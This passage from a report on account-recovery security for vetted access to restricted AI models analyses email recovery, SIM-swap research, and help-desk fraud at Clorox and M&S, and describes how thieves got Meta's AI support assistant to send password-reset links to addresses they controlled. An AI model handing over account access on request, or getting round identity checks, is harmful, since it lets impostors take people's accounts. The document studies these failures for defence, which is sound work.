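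The lower figure in the last row doesn't show that sites became stricter between 2022 and 2024. Wang and colleagues tested only the automated routes, whereas Amft and colleagues regained many of their accounts by asking a person for help. Wang and colleagues also left out the extra checks that some sites make when a sign-in looks unusual, so the sites in their study may look weaker than they are.

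### What has changed since 2023

Email has remained a common way to reset passwords. Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Bonneau and Preibusch, in which 80% of 150 websites reset passwords by email, and a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, in which 89.1% of 239 did so using email alone. In their own tests in 2024, 43 of 48 sites (90%) did so when the user had no second factor. The samples differ, so the small rise means little, but there is no sign of a decline.

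In an audit presented in August 2025, Rao and Sonkeri tested 22 popular sites and found at least one weakness in the recovery process of every one. Some sites did not use MFA during recovery, some left other sessions open afterwards, and some kept recovery links valid for too long, in one case a week. They also counted less serious weaknesses, such as a missing activity log, so an intruder could not necessarily have taken over accounts at all 22. They recommend that sites always require two factors for recovery, end all other sessions once it succeeds, and send alerts through several channels. They argue more broadly that sign-in has moved from passwords towards fingerprints and passkeys, while recovery still relies on email and text messages.

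The main change at sign-in is the spread of passkeys. Fourteen of the 33 two-factor sites in the 2024 tests accepted them, and ten of those treated a passkey as a complete two-factor sign-in. But no site relied on passkeys alone. A passkey gives a user a safer way to sign in, but if the site keeps her old password, the less secure way remains, and someone with access to her mailbox may be able to reset that password.

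Research on passkeys from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns how sites offer and check them:

- Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons studied 111 websites between January and May 2025. They examined how users find, set up, use and remove passkeys, and found wide variation.
- *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) surveyed the 100,000 most popular sites. Adoption rose with popularity and often depended on outside identity providers.
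- Jannett, Mayer and colleagues, in *The State of Passkeys* (2026), collected data on 872 sites with passkeys and tested the security of 103. At 18 of these they found critical flaws that could let an attacker take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out.

These studies don't measure what happens when the owner loses the passkey, so the best evidence is still the earlier work on lost second factors. That evidence is indirect, because a site that has invested in passkeys may also have improved its recovery. The survey of 100,000 sites suggests that at many of them recovery happens elsewhere, because a user who signs in through an outside identity provider has to recover her account with that provider.

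### When an inbox can restore an account with a hardware key

Suppose a researcher signs in with a hardware key, and the service will also restore her account by email. The key protects her sign-in from phishing, but an intruder who gets into her mailbox can use email recovery to enter the account without the key.

The key still protects her against anyone who collects passwords and sign-in codes in bulk, because they would have to find and break into her mailbox separately. The key is much less of an obstacle to an intruder who targets her for her vetted access, and the hardware-key rules are mainly meant to stop that kind of intruder.

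She could protect the mailbox with the same hardware key. The mailbox then opens only with K, so E ⇐ K, and the rule reduces to X ⇐ K ∨ K, or simply X ⇐ K. An intruder now needs the key for either route, but if she loses the key, she is locked out of both the account and the mailbox. Email recovery can help her then only if the mailbox also opens in some other way, which an intruder can try too.

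A second hardware key, stored somewhere else, solves most of this problem, because she can lose one key without making either account easier to break into. A thief who copies the mailbox's session token from an infected laptop may still be able to read a recovery message.

Saved codes are a reasonable alternative to email for this user. Someone who gets into her mailbox can't get a random code kept on paper in a safe, and the service can check the code without having to judge a stranger's story. She gives up some of the key's resistance to phishing. The code also protects her only if the service refuses weaker evidence from people who say they have lost theirs. OpenAI has turned off email recovery for accounts under Advanced Account Security and issues recovery keys instead.

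Staff of a vetted firm usually have a mailbox that belongs to their employer, so email recovery is only as safe as how the employer's administrators reset mailbox passwords. An independent researcher depends on her mail provider. If the provider will restore her mailbox with a code sent by text message, as in the example from Hammann and colleagues, an intruder who controls her phone number can get into the mailbox and use it to recover the vetted account.

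## Recovery by phone number and SIM swaps

A code sent by text message goes to whichever SIM card the phone company currently links to the number. A service that relies on these codes therefore also relies on how the phone company decides who its customer is.

### Why a phone number is weak evidence of identity

A mobile carrier keeps a record that matches each phone number to one SIM card, the chip that identifies a device to the network. Carriers routinely change these records because customers lose, break and replace their phones. A SIM swap moves the number to another card at the same carrier, while a port-out moves it to a different carrier. In both cases, the old phone loses service, and calls and texts go to the new one.

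When someone enters a code sent by text, the website's operator can tell that someone read it, but usually not when the number was last moved to another SIM or how the carrier checked the person who requested the move. Carriers wrote their rules to keep customers connected, long before people could use a phone number to recover a bank or email account.

A carrier faces the same difficulty as the website. A customer who needs a new SIM card has often lost the phone that held the old one, so a code texted to the old card won't reach her. The carrier has to accept other evidence, which an impostor can try to supply.

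A phone number can also change hands without fraud, because a carrier may reassign it after a customer gives it up. Keverenge (2026), in *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*, notes that recycled numbers recently raised questions about access to private conversations on Garmin Messenger, a messaging service. If a researcher changes her number and forgets to update an old account, its recovery codes may go to a stranger.

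### The Princeton study

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how well five US carriers check these requests. Earlier evidence had been largely anecdotal. The Princeton University team invented ten customers and opened a prepaid account for each at every carrier, 50 in all. They used each account for at least a week to give it some history.

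Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card that the team held. They played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number and could use only the carrier's ordinary customer channels. If they couldn't answer a question within those limits, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. After each apparent success, the team made test calls to confirm the number had moved.

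| Carrier | Requests | Numbers moved |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 10 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 |
| Verizon | 10 | 10 |
| Tracfone | 10 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 39 (78%) |

Ten calls per carrier is a small sample, but ten successes out of ten is still informative. If a carrier had turned away 26% of such callers, the chance of all ten succeeding would have been just under 5%.

The carriers asked for six types of evidence: personal details, account records, device serial numbers, records of recent use, secrets such as a PIN, and codes sent to the customer's phone or email. Lee and colleagues consider PINs and codes sound, as long as customers can't choose an easily guessed PIN. They rate the other four types and answers to security questions as weak, because outsiders can often obtain the information. All five carriers used at least one weak type, although four already had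 a sound one available.

The secure checks did little to protect a phone number, because a caller who failed them could go on to the weakest one the carrier offered. In all 30 successful SIM swaps at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, one correct answer was enough, no matter how many earlier answers had been wrong.

At Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers never answered a challenge correctly. In all nine successful attempts, staff moved the number anyway, so the companies' software evidently did not require a completed check before a number could be moved. Staff at AT&T, Tracfone and US Mobile also revealed account details to some callers who had not yet passed a check. Lee and colleagues recommended better training but thought it insufficient alone, so they also wanted carriers to hide customer records from staff until the caller had passed a check.

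### How far the result generalises

The researchers describe their success rate as a lower bound, since real attackers may know more about a victim and try harder to seem credible. That is reasonable for the accounts they tested, but they tested only prepaid accounts, which they chose because opening one requires no credit check. Prepaid accounts made up 21% of US wireless connections at the time, or about 77 million.

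They later tried one ordinary contract account at each of the three large carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks than on prepaid accounts, but three accounts are too few to confirm a difference. If the difference was real, the weaker protection fell on customers with less money or poor credit, because carriers often market prepaid plans to them.

Customers could do little to protect themselves against SIM swaps. In September 2019 the team opened one more prepaid account at each of the five carriers and asked for extra protection, but none offered any.

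When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, began writing rules on SIM swaps in September 2021, its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, credited the study with finding that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed. Lee and colleagues quote her remark on the study's website. The study's design doesn't support so broad a claim. They measured only how often their own callers succeeded with new prepaid accounts at five chosen carriers. Nobody knows how many criminals' attempts fail, because a failed call leaves no victim to report it.

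### What a stolen number opened

The same team examined what an attacker could do with the number. They started from a public list of more than 1,300 websites and found 361 that offered text messages as a second factor. They could open accounts on 145 of these, and on each they recorded how users enrol, sign in and recover an account.

The worst arrangement can be written in the notation used above for email, with S standing for control of the phone number:

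X ⇐ P ∧ S

P ⇐ S

Some sites require a password and a texted code to log in but also reset the password by text, so anyone who controls the phone number can get into the account. Lee and colleagues called this "doubly insecure" and found that 17 of the 145 sites they studied (12%) allowed it. Thirteen of the 17 made this setup the default or recommended it.

A larger group of 83 sites recommended or required settings that would let in someone who had both the phone number and the password. Requiring both is safer, but many passwords have already leaked.

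Seven sites enrolled people in text-message codes without telling them, using a number they had given for another purpose, such as recovery. If a user then chose an authenticator app, the text-message codes still worked as well. At four of these sites, the enrolment made control of the phone number enough to get into the account. Another ten sites recommended a strong method and then suggested a weak backup, such as text messages or personal questions.

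The researchers told the carriers and their trade association about the findings in July 2019. In January 2020 T-Mobile replied that it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers. US Mobile, which runs on Verizon's and T-Mobile's networks, told the trade press that security was a top priority and that it could not comment on the experiment's details, according to FierceWireless' *Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud*.

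Lee and colleagues notified all 17 websites in January 2020, but nine had still not fixed the flaw when the final paper appeared that August. The researchers blamed failures in the companies' processes for handling vulnerability reports. They also examined multi-factor products that three vendors sell to businesses and judged that two of them gave customers too little control over the balance between security and convenience.

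Nobody seems to have repeated the carrier experiment on the same scale, though the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues examined similar questions for websites.

### The takeover of the SEC's account

On 9 January 2024, a post on the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Investors had been awaiting that decision. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

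The SEC (2024) reported that two days after the incident, the agency and its carrier established that an intruder had taken control of the phone number tied to the agency's X account. The intruder got the number through the carrier, without entering the SEC's systems, and used it to reset the account's password.

X's support staff switched off the account's multi-factor authentication in July 2023, at the request of SEC staff who were having trouble getting into the account. It stayed off for about six months, until after the takeover. The SEC does not specify what kind of second factor the account had used. Codes texted to the same number would not have stopped this intruder, but an authenticator app or a hardware key probably would have, unless someone could persuade X's support staff to remove it again.

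The SEC reacted fairly quickly. The false post went up at 4:11 pm, staff warned the public from the chair's account at 4:26 pm, and the agency believes the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30 pm. By then the market had moved. An intruder with an hour in a vetted account might not finish a long attack, but could copy private work or use the model heavily.

Eric Council Jr., a 26-year-old from Alabama, carried out the swap and was sentenced to 14 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*, he impersonated the victim with a forged identity card, using personal information that his co-conspirators had supplied. Other people then posted the false announcement. In his guilty plea, he admitted receiving about $50,000 for SIM swaps over the previous six months, the department reports.

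In the Princeton experiment, Lee and colleagues succeeded where carriers asked weak questions or none. Council, however, got past an identity check with a false document, so a carrier would not solve the problem just by replacing its questions with a request for a document. The payments he received also suggest that someone who wants an account doesn't need to know how to take over a phone number, because specialists will do it for a fee.

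In *SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2024), the SEC Office of Inspector General listed the takeover of the agency's social media account under the challenge of protecting systems and data.

### The FCC's rules

The FCC adopted rules against SIM-swap and port-out fraud in November 2023, citing the Princeton research more than 50 times. Under the rules, a carrier must securely authenticate a customer before it moves a number and must notify the customer immediately of any request. Carriers must also offer an account lock, train their staff, keep records and have a process for handling failed authentication attempts, according to *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port-Out Requests* (2023), a summary by the law firm HWG. The rules cover both prepaid and contract customers and include companies that resell another carrier's service, so they apply to all five carriers in the study.

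Several of these duties address weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found. For example, a process for failed attempts could stop a caller from trying one challenge after another until they pass one. The researchers had suggested a 24-hour delay with a warning to the customer, or a temporary refusal.

The FCC's rules (FCC, 2023) took effect on 8 January 2024, except for ten provisions that require carriers to collect information. The FCC delayed those indefinitely, because the White House's Office of Management and Budget has to review such requirements, and said it would announce a date later. In June 2024 several trade associations asked for more time to comply with all the rules, until 10 March 2025 or the end of that review. The FCC bureau in charge granted part of the request and refused the rest, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap, Port-Out Fraud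 Compliance Deadlines* (2024). Because of the delays, it is hard to attribute any particular fall in fraud to the rules, and careful carriers' practices probably owe at least as much to their own decisions as to the rules.

It is also hard to tell whether the rules work, because carriers don't have to report SIM-swap figures to the FCC regularly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, wanted a requirement to report fraud incidents. In its *APA Comments*, EPIC welcomed the rules, asked the FCC not to delay them, and urged it to close loopholes that let carriers avoid liability in court.

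### How much SIM swapping has declined

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from victims, received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025 (IC3, 2026). It received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so SIM swaps accounted for about one in a thousand.

The true number is probably higher than 971. Many victims never complain to the FBI, and someone who loses money after a swap may report it as identity theft, which drew 31,675 complaints, or as a breach of personal data, which drew 67,456. Even several times 971 would be far fewer than the 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing.

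In November 2026, T-Mobile announced that successful SIM swaps among its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022. Keverenge writes that the company credits tighter identity checks, biometric verification, and two locks that customers can turn on, SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection. T-Mobile also gave its employees hardware security keys and reports that the number of staff credentials lost to phishing fell by more than 99%. This also helps protect customers' numbers, since an intruder with an employee's sign-in may not need to deceive anyone at the support desk to take over a number.

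T-Mobile chose the measure and the starting year for its reported 99% decline in SIM swaps. It did not give the number of swaps, so the decline could be from 10,000 cases to 100 or from 500 to five. It also has a reason to want good news, because it paid $33 million after a SIM swap cost one customer $38 million in cryptocurrency. Still, a change that large is unlikely to be a counting artifact. T-Mobile continues to report the decline even though in 2025 it restored customers' ability to move their own SIM through its app, which it had restricted in 2022 over security concerns. This suggests that carriers can make SIM swaps much rarer if they try, and that T-Mobile has probably done so, but we can infer little about other carriers from its result.

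A lock blocks changes until the customer removes it, which works well while she still has her phone and her carrier account. If she loses both, the carrier must either refuse her a new SIM card or let her remove the lock with some other evidence. The protection then depends on that evidence, and a forged identity card like the one Council used may be enough to get the lock removed.

Notices to customers also offer limited protection. Lee and colleagues found that a SIM swap usually takes no more than two hours and is often instantaneous. A text warning sent after the swap would go to the thief's phone, so a useful notice has to be sent before the swap or through another channel.

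A low national count is only partly reassuring for a vetted researcher. Each SIM swap takes effort against one particular person, so criminals tend to reserve it for valuable targets, such as owners of large cryptocurrency holdings, and most people will never experience one. A researcher whose account opens a restricted cyber model is closer to those victims, so what matters to her is how likely an attempt is to succeed once someone has targeted her. T-Mobile's percentage doesn't measure that likelihood either, because successful swaps would also fall if criminals tried less often.

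### Why a hardware key doesn't help

In a 2016 draft of its digital identity guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed phasing out text-message codes. A year later it softened this to "restricted", a label for options with known risks, and it has since set out rules for account recovery. The restricted label applied to codes used for authentication, which usually accompany a password. In recovery, the code may be the only evidence of who the user is, so the same weakness does more damage.

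If the researcher signs in with a hardware key, K, and the service also resets accounts by text, the rule for her account is:

X ⇐ K ∨ S

As with email recovery, the key then protects only the sign-in. It doesn't make S harder to obtain, because the carrier decides who gets the number without knowing that the key exists.

The fix is to stop accepting the phone number as a way into the account, as OpenAI does under Advanced Account Security. A service that lets users add a key but keeps the phone number as a convenience still lets attackers use the easier route. So does one that removes the number from sign-in but not from password resets, which separate software often handles.

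An attacker who takes over her phone number may still get into her account indirectly, through a mail provider, passkey-syncing company or employer that accepts a texted code. She can remove the number from the accounts she controls and turn on her carrier's locks to protect the rest. She should set up another recovery method before removing the number, because it may be her only backup.

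## Support desks run by people and by AI

Employers and websites have support desks, as phone carriers do, but theirs can change the sign-in itself. A vetted researcher at a security firm who loses her phone will probably call the firm's IT desk first, and whoever answers must decide whether the caller is really her.

### What a desk can change

Most desks can set a new password, and many can remove a user's lost MFA device or enrol a replacement. Some can also change the email address or phone number on the account. An impostor who obtains a new password has one factor, and a newly enrolled device gives them another. If the desk changes the contact details to the impostor's, later warnings and recovery codes go to the impostor, so the owner may not find out that anything has changed.

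The notation used above for email and text messages also works for a desk. Let D stand for convincing the desk, P for the password and A for an authenticator app. If the desk can replace both credentials, the rules are:

X ⇐ P ∧ A

P ⇐ D

A ⇐ D

If the desk (D) can reset both the password (P) and the app (A), replacing P and A with D gives X ⇐ D ∧ D, or simply X ⇐ D. The owner uses two factors each time she signs in, but an impostor only has to convince the desk. If the desk can reset only the password, the result is X ⇐ D ∧ A, and the impostor still needs her app. The harm a deceived desk can do depends at least as much on its powers as on how careful its staff are.

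### Why desks favour quick help

A locked-out employee often can't work until support staff restore access, and nearly everyone who calls is genuine. Staff hear immediately from the genuine callers they turn away, but they may never learn that they helped an impostor.

A stricter identity check can turn away far more genuine callers than impostors. Suppose a support desk handles 10,000 reset requests a year, and five come from impostors, all of whom succeed. Suppose also that a stricter check would stop four of the five but turn away 2% of genuine callers. The desk would then refuse about 200 genuine callers, or 50 for each impostor it stopped.

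The stricter check is worth having only if a fraudulent reset costs, on average, more than 50 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If each refusal costs $500 in lost work, the break-even point is $25,000. Many accounts are worth less than that to a thief, but one that gives access to a company's whole network or to a restricted cyber model is probably worth far more. A desk that applies one rule to every caller will therefore be too strict for most callers or too lax for a few.

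Many firms hire an outside company to run their support desk, and that company may not bear the losses from its mistakes. It hears from its client about slow service every week, but the client bears most of the loss from a break-in unless it can recover the money in court.

Consumer services have another reason to hurry, because they have many users and few support staff. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog as saying that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta, which owns Instagram, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised it would make recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

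### Deceiving the desk and posing as the desk

News reports use phrases such as "help-desk attack" for two different frauds. In one, an impostor convinces the desk that they are an employee or customer. In the other, the impostor pretends to work for the desk and deceives an employee.

*IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes a recent campaign of the second type, which the security company Arctic Wolf is tracking. Without involving the real help desk, callers posing as internal IT staff direct employees, most often directors, vice-presidents and other executives, to a fake sign-in page. The page captures the password, the MFA approval and finally a session token, which the thieves use to copy company files and extort the victim.

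The two frauds need different defences. Arctic Wolf recommends MFA that a fake page cannot relay, and passkeys qualify. But a passkey gives much less protection against someone who persuades the real desk to remove it and enrol another. The rest of this section covers fraud against the real desk.

### Clorox and its contractor

The most detailed public account of a support desk being deceived comes from a lawsuit. In July 2025 the American cleaning products maker Clorox sued the IT services company Cognizant over a cyberattack in August 2023. Cognizant ran Clorox's service desk under an arrangement that began in 2013, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*.

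The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* summarises the complaint. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023, desk staff gave an impostor new passwords for one employee's Okta sign-in account and for the company's virtual private network, which gives staff remote access to internal systems. They also reset the employee's Microsoft MFA twice and the Okta credentials a second time, and changed the phone number that received the employee's texted codes. According to Clorox, nobody checked the caller's identity during any of the calls or sent the emails that should have alerted the employee and their manager.

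The intruder used this access to study the company and identify a second employee, who worked in IT security. The desk then reset the second employee's MFA for Okta and Microsoft. That employee's account had privileged access to Clorox's network.

Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours. It still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Its products became scarce in shops, and sales volume fell by 6% over the next six months. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million and says it spent $49 million on repairs. It has recovered $100 million from insurers.

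Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also blames the size of the loss on weak internal defences at Clorox. In its published statement, Cognizant disputes who was responsible more than what happened on the calls, for which Clorox has produced transcripts. Both companies can be partly right, because resetting credentials without checks is dangerous, and so is running a network in which access to two employees' accounts can lead to a shutdown.

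In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Clorox can now try to prove its account, which so far is only one side's version.

From January 2023, Clorox's written procedure required desk staff to direct callers to MyID, a tool employees used to verify themselves and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, staff had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. If the complaint is accurate, the procedure failed because the desk's software let staff skip it. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness at two phone carriers.

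The fallback was also weak because outsiders can often discover details such as a manager's name and a username. An agent who followed the procedure exactly might still have helped a prepared impostor. Better training would have addressed the failure that Clorox alleges, but it would not have fixed this weakness in the procedure.

The case is directly relevant to vetted access because Okta sells the kind of system firms use to provide single sign-on. At a firm with Daybreak Red, a support desk that can reset both the password and the MFA on an employee's SSO account could therefore let an impostor reach the restricted model.

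### Marks and Spencer

The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) suffered a similar loss but has disclosed less about how it happened. Attackers entered its systems on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed two days later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs on 8 July 2025 (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025) that the attackers had used a "sophisticated impersonation" of one of the company's third-party users, according to Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025).

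M&S believed two groups were behind the attack, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). They were Scattered Spider, a loose network of criminals known for impersonation, and DragonForce, which deals in ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays).

M&S could not take online orders for more than six weeks. DIGIT reports Norman's estimates that each week offline cost about £10 million in profit and that the whole incident cost £300 million. Six weeks at that rate is only a fifth of the total, so most of the loss must have come from other disruption. The company expected insurance to cover more than a third of the loss, and TheIndustry.fashion reports that M&S hoped to offset up to half.

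It is unclear from the press accounts of Norman's evidence which credentials the attackers obtained, or whether a support desk reset them. An impersonation involving an outside company could mean that the attackers deceived a support desk, but it could also mean another kind of fraud. Norman insisted that M&S had not left a back door open and said it had trebled its cybersecurity staff. According to The Grocer, he declined to answer directly when MPs asked whether M&S had paid a ransom.

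Clorox benefits if the fraud looks simple, because it wants a court to conclude that its contractor, Cognizant, made an elementary mistake. M&S wanted to show MPs and customers that it had not been careless, which gave it a reason to describe the fraud as sophisticated. Clorox's account is more credible on the details because it rests on recordings that Cognizant can check and challenge in court.

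In both cases the intruders got in through an outside company. The developer vets the firm that applies and relies on it to know its own staff, but a contractor's call centre that the developer never considered may have the power to reset those employees' credentials. The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview also got in through an outside vendor's environment, though not by deceiving a support desk.

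### Official advice and controlled tests

In May 2025, after the attacks on M&S and other British retailers, the National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks reset passwords, including how staff confirm a caller's identity, especially for accounts with far-reaching privileges.

In July 2025 the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the UK updated their joint advisory on Scattered Spider. The agencies warned that members pose as employees to get support desks to reset passwords and move MFA to a device the group controls. Their main recommendations are to keep offline backups, require phishing-resistant MFA and control which programs can run on company computers.

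The British advice deals more directly with the support desk. Phishing-resistant MFA blocks many of the group's other methods, such as fake sign-in pages, but it doesn't protect an account if an attacker can trick the desk into replacing it. Offline backups help a company rebuild after ransomware, but they would do little for an AI developer after an intruder has used its restricted model.

None of this advice has a measured success rate. The best controlled evidence on support staff comes from customer service. Lee and colleagues moved 39 of 50 phone numbers by calling carriers, and Amft and colleagues regained 37 of 71 website accounts, many by writing to support. Employers' IT desks are harder to study because a researcher needs the employer's permission, and a company that hires testers has little reason to publish an embarrassing result. Lawsuits and parliamentary hearings cover only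 successful, costly attacks, so they don't show how often IT desks turn impostors away.

A good refusal rate can be misleading if the desk treats every call as new, because an impostor can keep calling until an agent accepts them. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an impostor. If the impostor calls seven agents, the chance that at least one accepts them is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A desk can prevent this by recording each failed check on the account, where the next agent will see it, and by warning the owner.

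### Meta's AI support assistant

404 Media reported that in March 2026 Meta began offering its AI support assistant, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes the assistant as a replacement for human agents in routine recovery.

Within weeks, thieves were using the system to take over Instagram accounts. When someone asked for a password reset, the system could send the link to an email address that had never belonged to the account, and whoever received it could choose a new password.

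Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". It said a bug in a separate part of the code kept the system from properly checking whether the requested address matched the one on file.

If this explanation is right, many headlines overstated how much the case depended on talking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The language model passed on a request, as Meta had designed it to, and the conventional software behind it failed to reject that request. A better-behaved model might have refused some of the suspicious requests, but would have been a poor substitute for the missing check. However, Meta has an interest in presenting the incident as an ordinary bug, since it had promoted the assistant as safe enough to handle account security.

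The official filings give these dates and figures:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Date of the breach in Meta's filing |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the flaw, disables the tool and cancels outstanding reset links |
| 5 June | Meta writes to Nebraska's attorney general |
| 19 June | Date Meta gave for notifying affected users |

The filing, on the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), lists 20,225 people affected. Meta treats its figures as upper bounds, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter *this week in security*, treated this one as a minimum. Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords had changed through the tool, and that an intruder had probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the rightful owners, as SecurityWeek also explains.

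The start date is less certain. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had been discussing the vulnerability since March. Even by Meta's dates, it lasted 44 days, and the total of up to 20,225 accounts is an average of up to about 460 a day. The takeovers were probably not spread evenly over that period, because word spread widely on Telegram only on 31 May.

Many of the thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Krebs on Security reports that the stolen names allegedly had a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Others wanted publicity. That same weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that the hacker had used this flaw.

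A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Some outsiders said Meta had removed only a visible button. Meta wrote in its letter that it had disabled the vulnerable code the day it discovered the problem. Some of the later reports may have come from people who had lost access earlier or received one of Meta's own security resets, though that would not explain all of them.

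Meta required owners of the affected accounts to pass a security check before regaining access, and told them to reset their passwords. It said it would fix the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems across its other platforms.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Reports disagree about whether accounts with two-factor authentication were safe. Meta wrote that a thief who had reset a password could sign in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget issued a correction on 10 June clarifying that thieves had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not taken them over. Krebs on Security reports that the people who published a video of the attack also said the method had failed on every account with multi-factor authentication.

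The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, by contrast, reported that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. The most specific evidence for this comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known analyst of apps' hidden features. She said she lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication turned on, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. This happened after Meta had announced its fix.

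Meta's count of 20,225 accounts includes only those without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether anyone took over an account that had it.

Two-factor authentication probably blocked this method. Meta has a motive to say so, but the attackers, who had reason to exaggerate what they could do, admitted the same limit. Wong's case may have involved another flaw or another stolen credential, or Meta's explanation may be incomplete. One unexplained case does not show that the protection failed in general, but it is a reason not to call it complete.

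In the notation above, Meta's assistant could replace P but apparently not A. If an account had only a password, a thief who fooled the assistant could sign in (X ⇐ D). If it also had an authenticator app, the thief needed that too (X ⇐ D ∧ A). Clorox says its support desk could replace both P and A. Meta's assistant failed for thousands of people, but protected accounts mostly stayed safe because Meta had given it less power than Clorox's desk had.

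### How the two kinds of desk compare

The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making such a change. Clorox's complaint describes several calls in which human agents did not. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the security company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and just as easy to trick. It seems that both kinds of desk can fail, but in different ways.

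| | Desk run by people | Desk run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Varies by agent: Tracfone's staff moved six of ten numbers for similar callers | The code applies the same check to everyone, so a missing check is missing for everyone |
| Speed | Clorox's desk allegedly made several resets in a day | Some Instagram names changed hands within minutes, according to The Decoder |
| Scale | Two employees' accounts at Clorox | Up to 20,225 accounts in 44 days |
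| Audit | Recorded calls, if the desk keeps them | Complete records of requests and changes, if the service keeps them |

Consistency helps an AI desk when its checks are sound. If a check is built into the software and the model can't waive it, the desk won't make an exception because a caller is upset or a shift has been long. The model's own judgement is less dependable, since its answers can change with the wording of a request. When a check is missing, an AI desk makes the same mistake every time, and anyone who learns of it can exploit it. With human agents, the weakness created by a careless one lasts only until a caller reaches someone more careful.

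An AI desk can also answer any number of people at once, which removes the bottleneck that made Instagram's support so slow. The same bottleneck used to limit thieves, because each fraudulent call took up an agent's time. The extra capacity is of little use to someone who wants one vetted researcher's account. But the number of accounts stolen is a poor guide to the harm, since the damage at Clorox began with a single employee's account.

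An AI support desk is easier to audit than a human one, but Meta's case shows the limits of that advantage. Meta could identify which resets had gone through the tool, cancel the outstanding links and put every affected account behind a new check. An employer with a human desk would have to search through recordings, and Clorox could produce its recordings only because someone had kept them. But Meta could not tell from its records which resets had gone to thieves and which to owners, so it could give only an upper bound on the number of thefts.

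The records did not lead to quick discovery either. Clorox noticed its intruder in three hours and M&S in two days, while Meta took 44 days by its own dates. The comparison is a little unfair, because Clorox and M&S were watching for intruders in their own networks, whereas Meta, like providers of vetted access, had to notice that some account recoveries that looked ordinary were false.

Victims can report a fraud that doesn't show up in the records, if they can reach someone. People who lost their Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. A service that automates its support desk needs a separate channel for reporting wrongful resets. Whoever receives those reports should be able to freeze an account quickly but not hand it over, since an impostor could use the same channel. A false report would then delay the owner, but she would keep her account.

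An AI support desk is easier to repair than one run by people. Meta shut down its assistant for everyone on the day it discovered the problem, whereas an employer has to retrain each human agent, and the training may not last. The shutdown also closed a recovery route for legitimate users who were locked out.

### Taking the decision away from the desk

The remedy for both kinds of desk is the same: the desk should lack the power to override strong credentials. If a service lets a user sign in with a hardware key, K, but allows its desk to replace the key, the rule for the account is:

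X ⇐ K ∨ D

If a support desk can restore access without the key, an intruder can ignore the key and target the desk. Removing that power makes the key the only way in, so it no longer matters how persuasive the caller is or how rushed the agent is.

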